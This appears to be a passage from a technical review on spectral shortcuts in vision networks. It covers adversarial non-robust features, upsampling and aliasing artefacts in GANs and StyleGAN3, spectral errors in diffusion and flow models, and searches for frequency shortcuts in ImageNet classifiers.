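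Success on high-pass images does not prove that a network trained on ordinary photographs uses the same detail. Band ablation tests this more directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, removed one frequency at a time from CIFAR-10 pictures and recorded how far the network's score for a class fell. The lowest frequency mattered most to every network they tried. An ordinary ResNet also depended on middle and high frequencies, while adversarially trained networks depended on them much less. In one example picture, removing the frequencies that mattered most made a difference that was very hard to see.

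### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, approached the question without filtering anything. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have a mean of zero. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if it still points to the right label after an attacker has made the worst change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to notice:

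average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A feature is useful and non-robust if it helps classify ordinary photographs but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people do not see.

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a picture of, say, a dog, picked another class, such as cat, and added a small adversarial perturbation that made an ordinary trained network classify the picture as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still plainly see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unmodified pictures with correct labels.

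In one version, they chose the new class at random. In another, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, such as labeling all dogs as cats. A network that learned from visible shapes in this second version would label real dogs as cats and do badly on the test. Restricted ImageNet, in the table below, is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
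|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks did far better than chance even when everything a person could see in the training pictures suggested the wrong answer. They must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also predicted the labels of ordinary photographs.

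One objection is that a perturbation towards "cat" might include a faint but ordinary cat shape. Ilyas and colleagues cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. Leakage cannot easily explain the fixed version, where the original shapes are much stronger and mislead the network. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful. Predictive features therefore explain only some adversarial examples.

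Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions if their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps slightly, by εᵢ, with each of many unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of those features by a small amount δᵢ raises "cat" by the sum of the products δᵢεᵢ, which can be large even though each product is tiny. On this account, the perturbation is a mixture of many ordinary features and need not resemble any faint pattern in photographs of cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from relabelled pictures because the mixture contains useful features.

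Their evidence comes mainly from toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. More overlap made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could measure overlap only indirectly in a real ResNet-18, and they did not rerun the relabelling experiment. If they are right, that experiment is weaker evidence that photographs contain predictive detail people miss. This would not affect the other result, because Yin and colleagues used filters and no perturbations.

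The features in the relabelling experiment need not be in the high band either, because non-robust features are not defined by frequency. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered randomly chosen pictures until a network's internal response matched its response to a different picture. Wang, Yang and colleagues repeated this and compared the altered pictures with the starting ones. The changes were mostly in the middle frequencies for an ordinary network and mostly in the low frequencies for an adversarially trained one.

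People also seem able to recognise these features to some extent. In an experiment described in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most images, they picked the right one more often than chance.

### Transformers and image-text models

An early experiment tested whether a vision transformer would rely on a fine cue or an obvious one. In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) used 20,000 pictures, half of them portraits with two added marks: a pattern of rows darkened by 10%, and a small white square in a random place. Either mark was enough to tell the two halves apart. The transformer reached 100% accuracy, and maps of its attention covered the striped areas but not the square. After they smoothed away the stripes, attention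 moved to the square and accuracy was 99.8%.

Attention maps are indirect evidence. Testing the trained network on pictures with only one of the marks would have measured how much it depended on each. The stripes may also have been visible. On a display with a gamma of 2.2, darkening by 10% gives a contrast of about 11%, roughly four times the threshold for seeing one-pixel stripes on plain grey at normal distance. A face could mask them, but the experiment may show a preference for a cue that covers most of the picture as much as for one people cannot see.

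Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) compared networks directly with people in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*. They added noise to photographs one octave (a doubling of frequency) at a time and measured how much it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. Only noise within a band about one octave wide disturbed the 14 people much. The 76 networks, including transformers, had sensitive bands between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide. A vision transformer, ViT-B, had the narrowest, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the widest. The networks' bands extended beyond the human one in both directions, so the networks were also vulnerable to coarse noise that people could ignore.

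*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, from February 2026, tests how removing fine detail from images affects a current type of model. The model, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, is a transformer that matches images with text. The researchers blurred distorted test pictures before giving them to the model, then compared its mistakes with those of people who had seen the unblurred versions. Error consistency measures how much two sets of mistakes fall on the same pictures, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

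| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, unblurred | 78% | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 72% | 0.37 |
| People (average) | 72% | 0.43 |

The blur halves the strength of a wave at about 0.075 cycles per pixel and removes nearly everything above 0.2. The model had evidently been using some of this detail, since its accuracy fell by six percentage points without it, and its mistakes became more like people's. The closer match in accuracy could explain part of the increase in consistency, since two observers with different error rates cannot err on all the same pictures. It is unlikely to explain all of the increase, because Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier, had an accuracy of 71% but a consistency of only 0.31.

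But people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. At the size shown, 0.075 cycles per pixel is about 6 cycles per degree, close to the peak of human sensitivity. Much of the detail the blur removed is easy to see with more time, so the extra accuracy came at least partly from detail that people had no time to use.

Other tests give less support to the idea that newer models favour faint, fine detail. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* compared how 45 image encoders, the parts of models that turn pictures into internal features, responded to striped patches with human data. No encoder followed the human sensitivity curve. OpenCLIP's response was irregular across frequencies, and the encoders tended to be less sensitive than people to low contrast. But the researchers measured the overall size of the change a pattern made to the encoder's output,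 and a small change in the right direction could still alter a label.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, used the internal activity of two kinds of encoder, CLIP and DINOv2, to predict how much of a picture's power lay in each of 12 frequency bands. A linear formula predicted this best from the middle layers and less well from layers nearer the output. The models therefore contain this information, though their answers may not depend on it. In models that combine images with text, the prompt may also change which frequencies matter. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) finds that the wording of a prompt shifts the balance between bands, with most of the weight in the middle ones. It notes that these middle bands include much of what earlier work called high frequency.

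Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested the close link that the 2019 papers had drawn between reliance on fine detail and vulnerability to attack. They studied convolutional networks trained to imitate activity recorded in human visual cortex, and found that the more robust networks depended less on the top octave of the spectrum. To test whether this explained the robustness, they trained other networks to favour particular frequencies by scrambling everything outside the chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training pictures. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness only modestly, although it changed the networks' reliance on frequency far more than imitating the brain had. Favouring the octave people use did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Reliance on fine detail may therefore not be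 the main cause of vulnerability, even though the two can occur together.

### Whether this counts as gaming

The detail these classifiers used did predict the label, and none of them hid anything. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people chose the notion of similarity by which the two pictures count as the same. If the designers wanted only correct labels for new photographs, a network that produces them using detail people cannot see has not taken a shortcut.

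But designers usually want the labels to stay correct when the camera, the weather or the image processing changes. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, as a rule that fails under such changes, so it takes an experiment to tell whether a feature is a shortcut. The relabelling test cannot tell, because its test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. A trace of how people gathered or compressed the pictures of one class would pass that test as easily as the texture of fur.

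Yin and colleagues measured how several changes affected ImageNet accuracy. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained on noisy images. Training on noisy images makes a network rely more on low frequencies.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% |

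The noise-trained network scored two points lower than the ordinary network on clean pictures but 25 points higher on noisy ones, which suggests that the ordinary network relied on fragile detail. In fog, however, the noise-trained network scored ten points lower. Fog mainly disturbs low frequencies, so relying on fine detail helped the ordinary network there and should not always be called a shortcut.

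*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* argues that a classifier more accurate than people must use features that people do not, which limits how closely it can match them. As with detail too fine for a radiologist to see, people cannot tell by looking whether such a feature belongs to the object or comes from the data collection. Testing the network on photographs of the same objects taken with other cameras and compressed differently would help to distinguish the two.

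## The case that odd spectra come from how generators are built

Lee, Jung and Seo (2024), in *Spectrum Translation for Refinement of Image Generation (STIG) Based on Contrastive Learning*, compared the spectra of CycleGAN's images with those of real ones and found a regular grid of bright spots, separate from the hidden photograph. They trace the grid to the layers that enlarge the picture inside the generator. StarGAN, the face editor, has the same kind of layer, and the spectra of its images show the same kind of grid. These layers would produce a grid even in a generator that hid no information.

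On the by-product view, most odd spectra are traces that the network's design leaves in the high frequencies. These traces don't improve the score, and they persist because neither people nor the training process detects them.

### Doubling a row of four pixels

Most generators begin with a small grid of numbers and repeatedly double its size. StyleGAN2, a face generator, starts at 4 by 4 and reaches 1,024 by 1,024 after eight doublings. Many generators do the doubling with a *transposed convolution*, which inserts a zero after every pixel and then applies a small learned filter to fill the gaps.

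A row of four pixels with brightness 3, 2, 1, 2 is a single smooth wave around an average of 2. Its Fourier coefficients are 8, 2, 0, 2. The 8 is the sum of the pixels. The first 2 is the wave, at 0.25 cycles per pixel, and the last 2 is the mirror image that every real-valued wave has in this transform.

Inserting zeros gives 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so the new coefficient number k is

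Σⱼ aⱼ · exp(−2πi · 2jk/8) = Σⱼ aⱼ · exp(−2πi · jk/4)

The right-hand side is the formula for the original four pixels, and it repeats once k passes 3, so the eight new coefficients are 8, 2, 0, 2, 8, 2, 0, 2, the old spectrum twice. The original content now lies below 0.25 cycles per pixel, and a mirrored copy fills the range from there to 0.5. The average brightness has a copy at 0.5 cycles per pixel, the frequency of one-pixel stripes, because every second pixel is now black.

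The next filter has to remove the copy. Two standard ways to enlarge an image are repeating each pixel (nearest-neighbour interpolation) and averaging neighbours (linear interpolation, or bilinear in two dimensions). Both are equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying a fixed filter. The table gives the strength of each wave in the doubled row.

| Cycles per pixel | Zeros inserted | Nearest neighbour | Linear | Perfect filter |
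|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.125 (the wave) | 2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.375 (copy of the wave) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 (copy of the average) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove the stripes. Linear interpolation leaves less of the wave's copy, but also weakens the wave itself by 15%.

A learned filter could do better, but a small one can improve only a little. A symmetric filter with the three weights b, a, b multiplies a wave of frequency f by a + 2b cos 2πf. Between 0 and 0.5 cycles per pixel, this factor only rises or only falls, so it can equal zero at one frequency at most, which is enough to erase the stripes but not a whole band of frequencies.

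Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, derive the copying for a signal of any length and then test the filters. They had a small network halve pictures in size and restore them. When the network enlarged the pictures by inserting zeros, the results had far too much power at high frequencies, and when it used interpolation, they had too little. They then added a penalty for errors in the spectrum. A single 3×3 filter could not correct the distortion however heavily they weighted the penalty, and three were not enough either, but three 5×5 filters removed much of it.

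The same arithmetic applies beyond pictures. A sound recording is made of samples over time instead of pixels, so a music generator that inserts zeros between samples also has to filter out the copies this creates in the spectrum.

### Spectra of generated faces

Around 2020, three groups found that the spectra of GAN images differ from those of photographs so consistently that very simple programs can tell them apart.

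Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, measured the top quarter of the spectrum, counting outwards to its corners. This range starts at about 0.53 cycles per pixel, which only diagonal patterns can reach. In photographs of faces, the strength of the waves just above this cut-off fell roughly as the fourth power of frequency, while in images from most generators it hardly fell at all. StyleGAN2's spectrum looked more natural at the cut-off, but it also flattened out at higher frequencies. A classifier using only the level and slope of this part of the spectrum was 99.2% accurate on 1,024-pixel images, though JPEG compression could lower this to 83.9%.

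Durall and colleagues detected fake faces using the strength at each frequency, averaged over all directions. Their accuracy was 100% on two collections of faces and 85% on single frames from manipulated videos.

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, compared photographs of real faces with faces generated by StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2. A linear classifier was 75.8% accurate when given pixel values and 100% accurate when given discrete cosine transform coefficients. People playing an online game with the same two kinds of face reportedly peaked at about 75%.

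These figures establish that the anomaly is present, but not that it helped the generator. A detector needs only a consistent difference between two sets of images, such as one caused by a scratch on a camera lens.

If upsampling causes the anomaly, better upsampling should reduce it. Frank and colleagues trained three versions of StyleGAN on 256-by-256-pixel photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling filter. They trained linear classifiers to detect the generated images.

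| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Accuracy from pixels | Accuracy from frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Bilinear | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Binomial (a wider filter) | 52.6% | 84.2% |

Wider upsampling filters made the generated bedrooms harder to spot, and the spectra looked smoother. Nothing else in the generator had changed, so this is good evidence that upsampling contributes to the odd spectra. The wider filters did not remove the trace completely, though. Even with the widest filter, the classifier still detected a grid-like pattern, and a small convolutional network could separate all three sets perfectly.

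### One changed layer

Durall and colleagues described the odd spectra as independent of the underlying architecture, and Dzanic and colleagues called them a systematic shortcoming. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) looked for counterexamples. They reasoned that a generator's earlier layers work on grids too coarse to hold the highest frequencies, so the fault should lie in the last step that doubles the image's resolution.

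They took three GANs (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP) and replaced that last step, keeping the training method, the objective, the discriminator and the rest of the generator. They tried zero insertion, nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation with various filters, for 39 runs in all. Every run with zero insertion had the anomaly. Of the 24 runs with interpolation, 22 produced spectra that fell off much like those of real photographs. The researchers judged this from plotted curves, but the results were similar when they trained Dzanic's classifier on images from the original GANs and applied it to images from the new ones. It detected between 68% and 99.9% of the images from generators with zero insertion, and less than 0.5% of those from generators with interpolation.

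The result refutes the claim that convolutional generators cannot produce a natural high-frequency band. It also strengthens the copied-spectra explanation, because the anomaly appeared with the step that makes the copies and disappeared without it. The remedy does not always work. In StarGAN, bilinear interpolation restored the natural decay but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues do not explain the difference.

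Chandrasegaran and colleagues also re-examined the penalty on spectral errors that Durall and colleagues had proposed for GAN training. The published code combined this penalty with nearest-neighbour interpolation and three 5×5 filters in the last step. They found that the penalty passed no gradient from the spectrum back to the generator and only rescaled its loss. The new layers alone gave a natural spectrum in two of the three GANs. The architecture therefore seems to account for most of the improvement.

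### Why the discriminator does not correct it

Strangely, the discriminator fails to detect a difference that a linear classifier detects every time. If it had detected the difference, training would have pushed the generator's filters to suppress the copies as far as they could.

*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) examines this dispute over whether the generator or the discriminator causes the artefacts by testing each separately. With a suitable loss, the generator's filters could learn to remove the artefacts, so upsampling cannot fully explain them. The discriminator had trouble with low-magnitude signals rather than with high frequencies as such. High frequencies in photographs have low magnitude, so the discriminator gives the generator little feedback for correcting errors there.

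The contrast between Frank's two classifiers fits this account. Before training on frequencies, Frank and colleagues took the logarithm of each coefficient and rescaled the results to the same variance, so the faint high frequencies varied as much as the strong low ones. A discriminator normally receives pixels, in which low frequencies dominate.

Making the discriminator more sensitive to image frequencies has proved difficult. Frank and colleagues added a second discriminator that received the cosine coefficients, and separately tried a penalty on them. These additions had no effect at a low weight, and at a high weight they dominated training, which collapsed.

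The generator's layers produce the copies, which remain because the discriminator is insensitive to faint signals. Nothing in this training responds much to the signal, whereas in CycleGAN a second generator used a faint signal to lower the loss.

### Texture that sticks to the screen

StyleGAN3 is harder to classify, because the unwanted signal came from the architecture and the network then learned to use it during training. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, noticed that when StyleGAN2 produced a smooth sequence of faces, the head moved but much of the fine detail, such as hair and fur, stayed at the same pixel positions.

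They blame *aliasing*. Sampling a wave above the grid's limit of 0.5 cycles per pixel produces a slower wave in its place. For example, a wave of 0.75 cycles per pixel has the same values at whole pixels as one of 0.25. Generators create waves above the limit whenever they apply a nonlinear step, such as setting all negative values to zero, because this puts sharp corners into smooth curves. Imperfect upsampling also leaves faint traces of the grid. After nearest-neighbour doubling, for example, a later layer can distinguish odd pixels from even ones. Since this happens at every scale, the network can infer absolute positions, although the designers wanted each detail to take its position from the coarser features around it.

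Karras and colleagues write that the network has the "means and motivation" to amplify even very slight aliasing and to build textures from it that stay fixed on the screen. The motivation arises because the discriminator receives still images, so the generator isn't penalized for hair that stays in place while the head moves.

To remove the leak, they rebuilt the generator in steps. They kept a margin around the picture so that its borders gave no clue to position, used much better upsampling filters, and applied each nonlinear step at double resolution before filtering and shrinking the result. Then they lowered the filters' cutoff frequency in all but the finest layers. To measure progress, they shifted the generator's input and compared the output with a shifted copy of the original picture. The table converts their measure from decibels into a typical (root-mean-square) error on the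 0–255 scale. FID is the Fréchet inception distance, and lower is better.

| Version, trained on unaligned faces | FID | Error after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can be shifted | 4.79 | 39 levels |
| Simplified generator | 5.21 | 27 |
| Margins and better upsampling | 6.02 | 15 |
| Filtered nonlinear steps | 6.35 | 7.5 |
| Lower cut-offs | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| Finished version (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 0.2 |

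In the middle rows, the score got worse as Karras and colleagues suppressed aliasing. They think the more likely explanation is that the new filters restricted what the internal layers could hold, rather than that StyleGAN2's quality depended on aliasing. The last two rows, where aliasing fell much further and the score recovered, support them.

A generator can therefore do as well without the leak, but StyleGAN2 may still have been using it. On faces aligned so that the eyes always fall in the same place, StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID, 2.70 against 2.79 and 3.07 for the two versions of StyleGAN3. On unaligned faces it was slightly behind both. Knowing absolute positions should be more useful when the training pictures are aligned, although differences this small could have other causes. The discriminator may also reward fixed positions. In StyleGAN3's aligned faces the teeth still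 did not turn with the head, and Karras and colleagues suspect that the discriminator had learned to score faces higher when the front teeth were at particular pixels.

By the looser definition, sticking texture is a reasonable candidate for a shortcut, since it helped the generator score well on still images without producing the motion the designers wanted. But it is a poor example of an invisible shortcut, because people see it at once in a video and miss it in a still only because nothing is moving.

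Another result in the same paper suggests that discriminators don't ignore high frequencies entirely. They can evidently detect when fine detail is missing altogether, even if they miss a slight error in its amount. In one version of StyleGAN3, the generator sometimes learned to produce fine detail slightly late, which made the discriminator's task trivial, and training collapsed. Karras and colleagues prevented this by blurring every image shown to the discriminator early in training.

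The redesign did not remove every trace, either. Karras and colleagues report that the spectra of StyleGAN3's images closely match those of the training data, but *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes banding on the skin in nearly all of StyleGAN3's showcase faces and none in StyleGAN2's. That observation comes from looking at samples, not from measurement. If it is right, a generator can have a natural average spectrum and still leave a recognisable, visible mark.

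### Diffusion and flow models

Most of this debate concerned GANs. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, tend to have a different fault. Lee and colleagues show that images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, have too little power at high frequencies instead of a grid of peaks.

Their explanation starts from what the model does at each step, which is to estimate the clean picture beneath the noise. For a picture whose power falls as one over the frequency squared, the best linear filter for this multiplies a wave of frequency f by

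H(f) = ᾱ / (ᾱ + (1 − ᾱ) f²)

Here ᾱ rises from near 0 to near 1 as the noise disappears, and a frequency of 1 is where the clean picture and pure noise have equal power. At ᾱ = 0.5, a wave with a frequency of 10 keeps 1% of its strength, and at ᾱ = 0.99 it keeps half. The filter lets through more fine detail as the picture forms, but never all of it, so Lee and colleagues expect the finest detail to come out weak. Real denoising networks are not linear filters, so the formula explains the direction of the error better than its size.

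Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion also have the older problem with resolution changes. They generate a compressed version of the picture and then decode it, and *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that their networks still use simple nearest-neighbour and bilinear steps to change resolution. It also notes that researchers have done little work on aliasing in these models compared with GANs and classifiers.

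Flow-matching models work from coarse to fine, as diffusion models do. In *CSFlow*, Galinska and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure, but use the measured spectrum of the training pictures in place of the one-over-frequency-squared rule. Their process runs from t = 0, pure noise, to t = 1, the finished picture, with the picture multiplied by t and the noise by 1 − t. A coarse wave with 100 times the power of the noise makes up half the power at its frequency by t = 0.09. A fine wave with a hundredth of the noise's power reaches that point only at t = 0.91, so the finest detail emerges only in the last few steps.

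How a model divides its effort among the steps should then affect its spectrum, and Galinska and colleagues measured this. They fine-tuned a flow model called JiT-H twice, once normally and once with more of the training and sampling devoted to the steps that form the frequencies people see best. For each version they computed the error

E(f) = |log P_generated(f) − log P_real(f)|

where P(f) is the average power at frequency f. The reweighted version had a smaller error across the spectrum. Between 1/32 and 1/8 of a cycle per pixel, the error fell by 33% to 51%. At the lowest frequency it fell by 1%, and at the highest by 6%. With the screen and distance they assume, the middle range corresponds to roughly 2.4 to 9.6 cycles per degree, where human sensitivity is high.

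Both versions had the same network, so upsampling cannot account for the improvement. Part of the original error must have come from how training and sampling were spread over the steps. The correction also improved the FID from 1.89 to 1.78, which suggests that the odd spectrum was a defect, not a source of reward. For a larger text-to-image model, people preferred the reweighted pictures in 65% of 393 comparisons. The spectral error in that model was probably part of a visible flaw, since the researchers link the weak middle and high frequencies to a "cartoonish" look.

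On ImageNet, though, scores were highest when the researchers mixed the weights based on human sensitivity with the model's usual ones, rather than using the human-based weights alone. They suggest that frequencies people barely see may still matter to the model, because an error at one step gives the next step an unfamiliar input. A frequency band can therefore be useful to a generator without carrying a hidden message.

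There is less evidence about autoregressive generators, which produce a picture piece by piece. Dzanic and colleagues tested one, VQ-VAE-2. Its autoregressive network chooses a grid of codes, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Its images had the least high-frequency content of any generator they tested. Dzanic and colleagues suggest that models in this family blur sharp edges slightly because they spread probability over too many possible images. The decoder draws the fine detail, so it is a more likely source of the missing high-frequency content than the autoregressive choice of codes.

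### Does the score depend on the anomaly?

The most direct test would be to filter the copied band out of finished GAN images and have the discriminator score them again (band ablation). None of these studies reports that test, but Chandrasegaran and colleagues come close. They trained similar generators with and without the anomaly and published the FID of each.

DCGAN had an FID of 88.6 (lower is better) in its original form, which showed the anomaly. Its FID was 87.5 and 84.7 in two versions where a last step with interpolation and one 5×5 filter removed the anomaly. The paper describes these scores as comparable, and by this comparison the anomaly did not improve DCGAN's FID.

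Other runs by Chandrasegaran and colleagues are less clear-cut. They inserted zeros with the same sizes and numbers of filters as in the interpolated versions, which allows 12 like-for-like comparisons. Zero insertion had the best FID in 11 of them. For example, DCGAN with zero insertion and one 5×5 filter scored 69.1, far better than with either form of interpolation. The abnormal high band itself may have helped, but it is more likely that inserted zeros leave the last filter freer to produce different detail at neighbouring pixels, with the odd spectrum as a side effect. The original DCGAN had the anomaly too, and its score was among the worst. These generators also weren't trained on FID, so the comparison can't settle the matter.

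Diffusion and flow models don't seem to gain from their shortage of fine detail, because in *CSFlow* the spectrum and the quality score improved together. Texture sticking is a stronger candidate for a shortcut. StyleGAN2 built its images partly from aliasing and may have come to rely on it, but StyleGAN3 reached similar scores without it, so aliasing wasn't necessary for those scores.

CycleGAN's hidden signal does help reduce its loss, since slight noise or JPEG compression ruined the reconstruction that the loss measures. But its images also contain the grid from upsampling, and a power spectrum alone isn't enough to distinguish the signal from the grid. Removing only the grid's spectral peaks from a generated map, and separately removing only the other fine detail, would show which of them the second generator needs to rebuild the photograph.

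## The case that shortcuts occur at any frequency

Several research groups think shortcuts can occur at any frequency, although CycleGAN's hidden photographs and the grid from upsampling both lie mostly in the high frequencies that carry fine detail. On their view, a network uses whatever separates its training classes most easily, whether or not people can see it. That may be a high band, a low one or a scattering of frequencies from both. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

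### Four classes made of waves

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made artificial pictures for *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* and chose which frequencies identified each picture's class. They divided the spectrum of a 32×32-pixel image into four bands of equal width, B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest). Each picture was a mixture of at least eight waves, drawn at random from the bands assigned to its class. As in photographs, lower frequencies were more common, with the chance of drawing a frequency at radius r proportional to 1/(r + 1).

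One band, b, set the classes apart.

| Class | Frequencies in its pictures |
|---|---|
| C0 | Every band except b, plus a fixed pattern of diagonal waves |
| C1 | Every band except b |
| C2 | All four bands |
| C3 | Band b only |

The researchers made four datasets, with b as a different band in each, and trained a ResNet-18 on each. They tracked the network's F1 score for every class during the first 500 training steps. C3 generally had the highest score at the start in all four datasets, even when its pictures contained only the highest band, B4. C0, with its fixed pattern, came next. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to reproduce a curve learn its slow variations first. If classifiers did the same, the network should have learned C3 late when b was B4.

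They also removed two of the four bands from the test pictures. C2 pictures contain every band, so a network that used the whole spectrum should have recognised fewer of them. The share it recognised fell by only one percentage point in one dataset and rose by one in another, so the network needed just part of the spectrum to identify the class.

The experiment shows that a network can learn high frequencies early. It doesn't show that a network would learn a faint high band before a strong low one, because a C3 picture made from B4 contains only fine detail. In a photograph, the same detail appears alongside much stronger broad shading. C3 was also designed to be the simplest class.

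### Dominant frequency maps

Wang and colleagues then studied photographs from ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared the average strength of each frequency in one class's images with its average strength in the other nine classes. Zebra images were unusually strong in the middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird images were unusually weak at almost all frequencies. Early in training, the network's "zebra" labels were generally correct more often than its other labels, and it identified a larger share of the hummingbird images than of images from other classes.

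To see which frequencies a trained network depended on, they removed one at a time from a class's pictures and recorded how much the loss rose. The *dominant frequency map* of a class marks the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most. They then filtered the test pictures of all ten classes to keep only those frequencies, and computed two rates:

- *True positive rate:* the share of the class's own pictures that the network still labels correctly.
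- *False positive rate:* the share of other classes' pictures to which the network gives this class's label.

If both are high, Wang and colleagues call the set of frequencies a *frequency shortcut*. Those frequencies alone are enough for the network to assign the label, even to pictures of something else. The table shows some of their results. VGG-16 is another convolutional network, and "restyled" means that the training pictures included copies with altered textures, which pushes networks towards using shape.

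| Network and class | True positives, full picture | False positives, full picture | True positives, 5% kept | False positives, 5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, zebra | 96% | 0.2% | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, container ship | 94% | 1.3% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-18, trailer truck | 96% | 2.2% | 6% | 0.2% |
| VGG-16, container ship | 96% | 1.3% | 70% | 42.0% |
| ResNet-18 restyled, Siamese cat | 96% | 1.1% | 98% | 54.7% |

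A network that answered "Siamese cat" to any badly damaged picture would score 100% on both rates, which would reveal nothing about how it recognises cats. The restyled network did this to some extent, giving the label to more than half of the other pictures. The zebra result is clearer because the two rates are far apart. It also fits the observation that the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra.

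Altering textures did not stop the network from finding shortcuts. It largely removed the zebra shortcut, which was a texture, but produced one for Siamese cats that was closer to a shape. A vision transformer given pictures filtered with the restyled network's maps still recognised 82% of the Siamese cats and 92% of the container ships, with false positive rates of 22% and 25%. These cues therefore come from the photographs rather than from one network's design.

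### A search through ImageNet

Removing one frequency at a time is slow, and it can miss a cue that several frequencies share. If two frequencies both carry a striped pattern, removing only one may leave the predicted label unchanged. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) instead tests random combinations of frequencies and narrows them down in stages.

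For a 224-pixel image, the first stage divides the spectrum into patches of 56×56 frequencies. The program draws hundreds of random sets, each with 60% of the patches. For each set, it filters training pictures to keep only the frequencies in that set and records the network's loss for each class. It then keeps the sets with the lowest losses. The next stage draws 60% of the 28×28 patches inside one of the surviving sets, and later stages repeat this with smaller patches, down to 2×2. After six stages, about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶) remains.

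One filtered run gives losses for many classes at once. The search took 220 hours on one graphics processor for a ResNet-18 and the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers estimate that the 2023 method would need 8,500 hours, assuming its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

On ImageNet-10, a shortcut counted as strong if the true positive rate on the filtered pictures was at least 60%. The new search found strong shortcuts for six classes: airliner, Siamese cat, ox, frog, zebra and container ship. The earlier method had found them only for zebra and Siamese cat. The difference was greatest for ox, where the rate was 90% with the new search and 2% with the old one. For zebra, the new search did slightly worse, at 70% compared with 80%.

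On the full ImageNet, strong shortcuts were uncommon but weak ones were not. The table shows the number of classes whose true positive rate exceeded each threshold when only about 5% of frequencies remained. CCT is a compact transformer that also has convolutional layers.

| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 60% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 16 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 18 | 1 |
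| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | 520 | 54 | 30 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 88 | 3 |

These counts ignore the false positive rate, which makes the strongest cases hard to interpret. The only class above 90% for ResNet-18 was "window screen", which the network recognised in 66% of the complete pictures but 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that the network relies on a few simple frequencies instead of learning more meaningful features. But a picture rebuilt from a few scattered frequencies is full of ripples, so almost any filtered photograph might look like wire mesh. Filtering pictures of other objects in the same way would show whether the network also classifies those as window screens.

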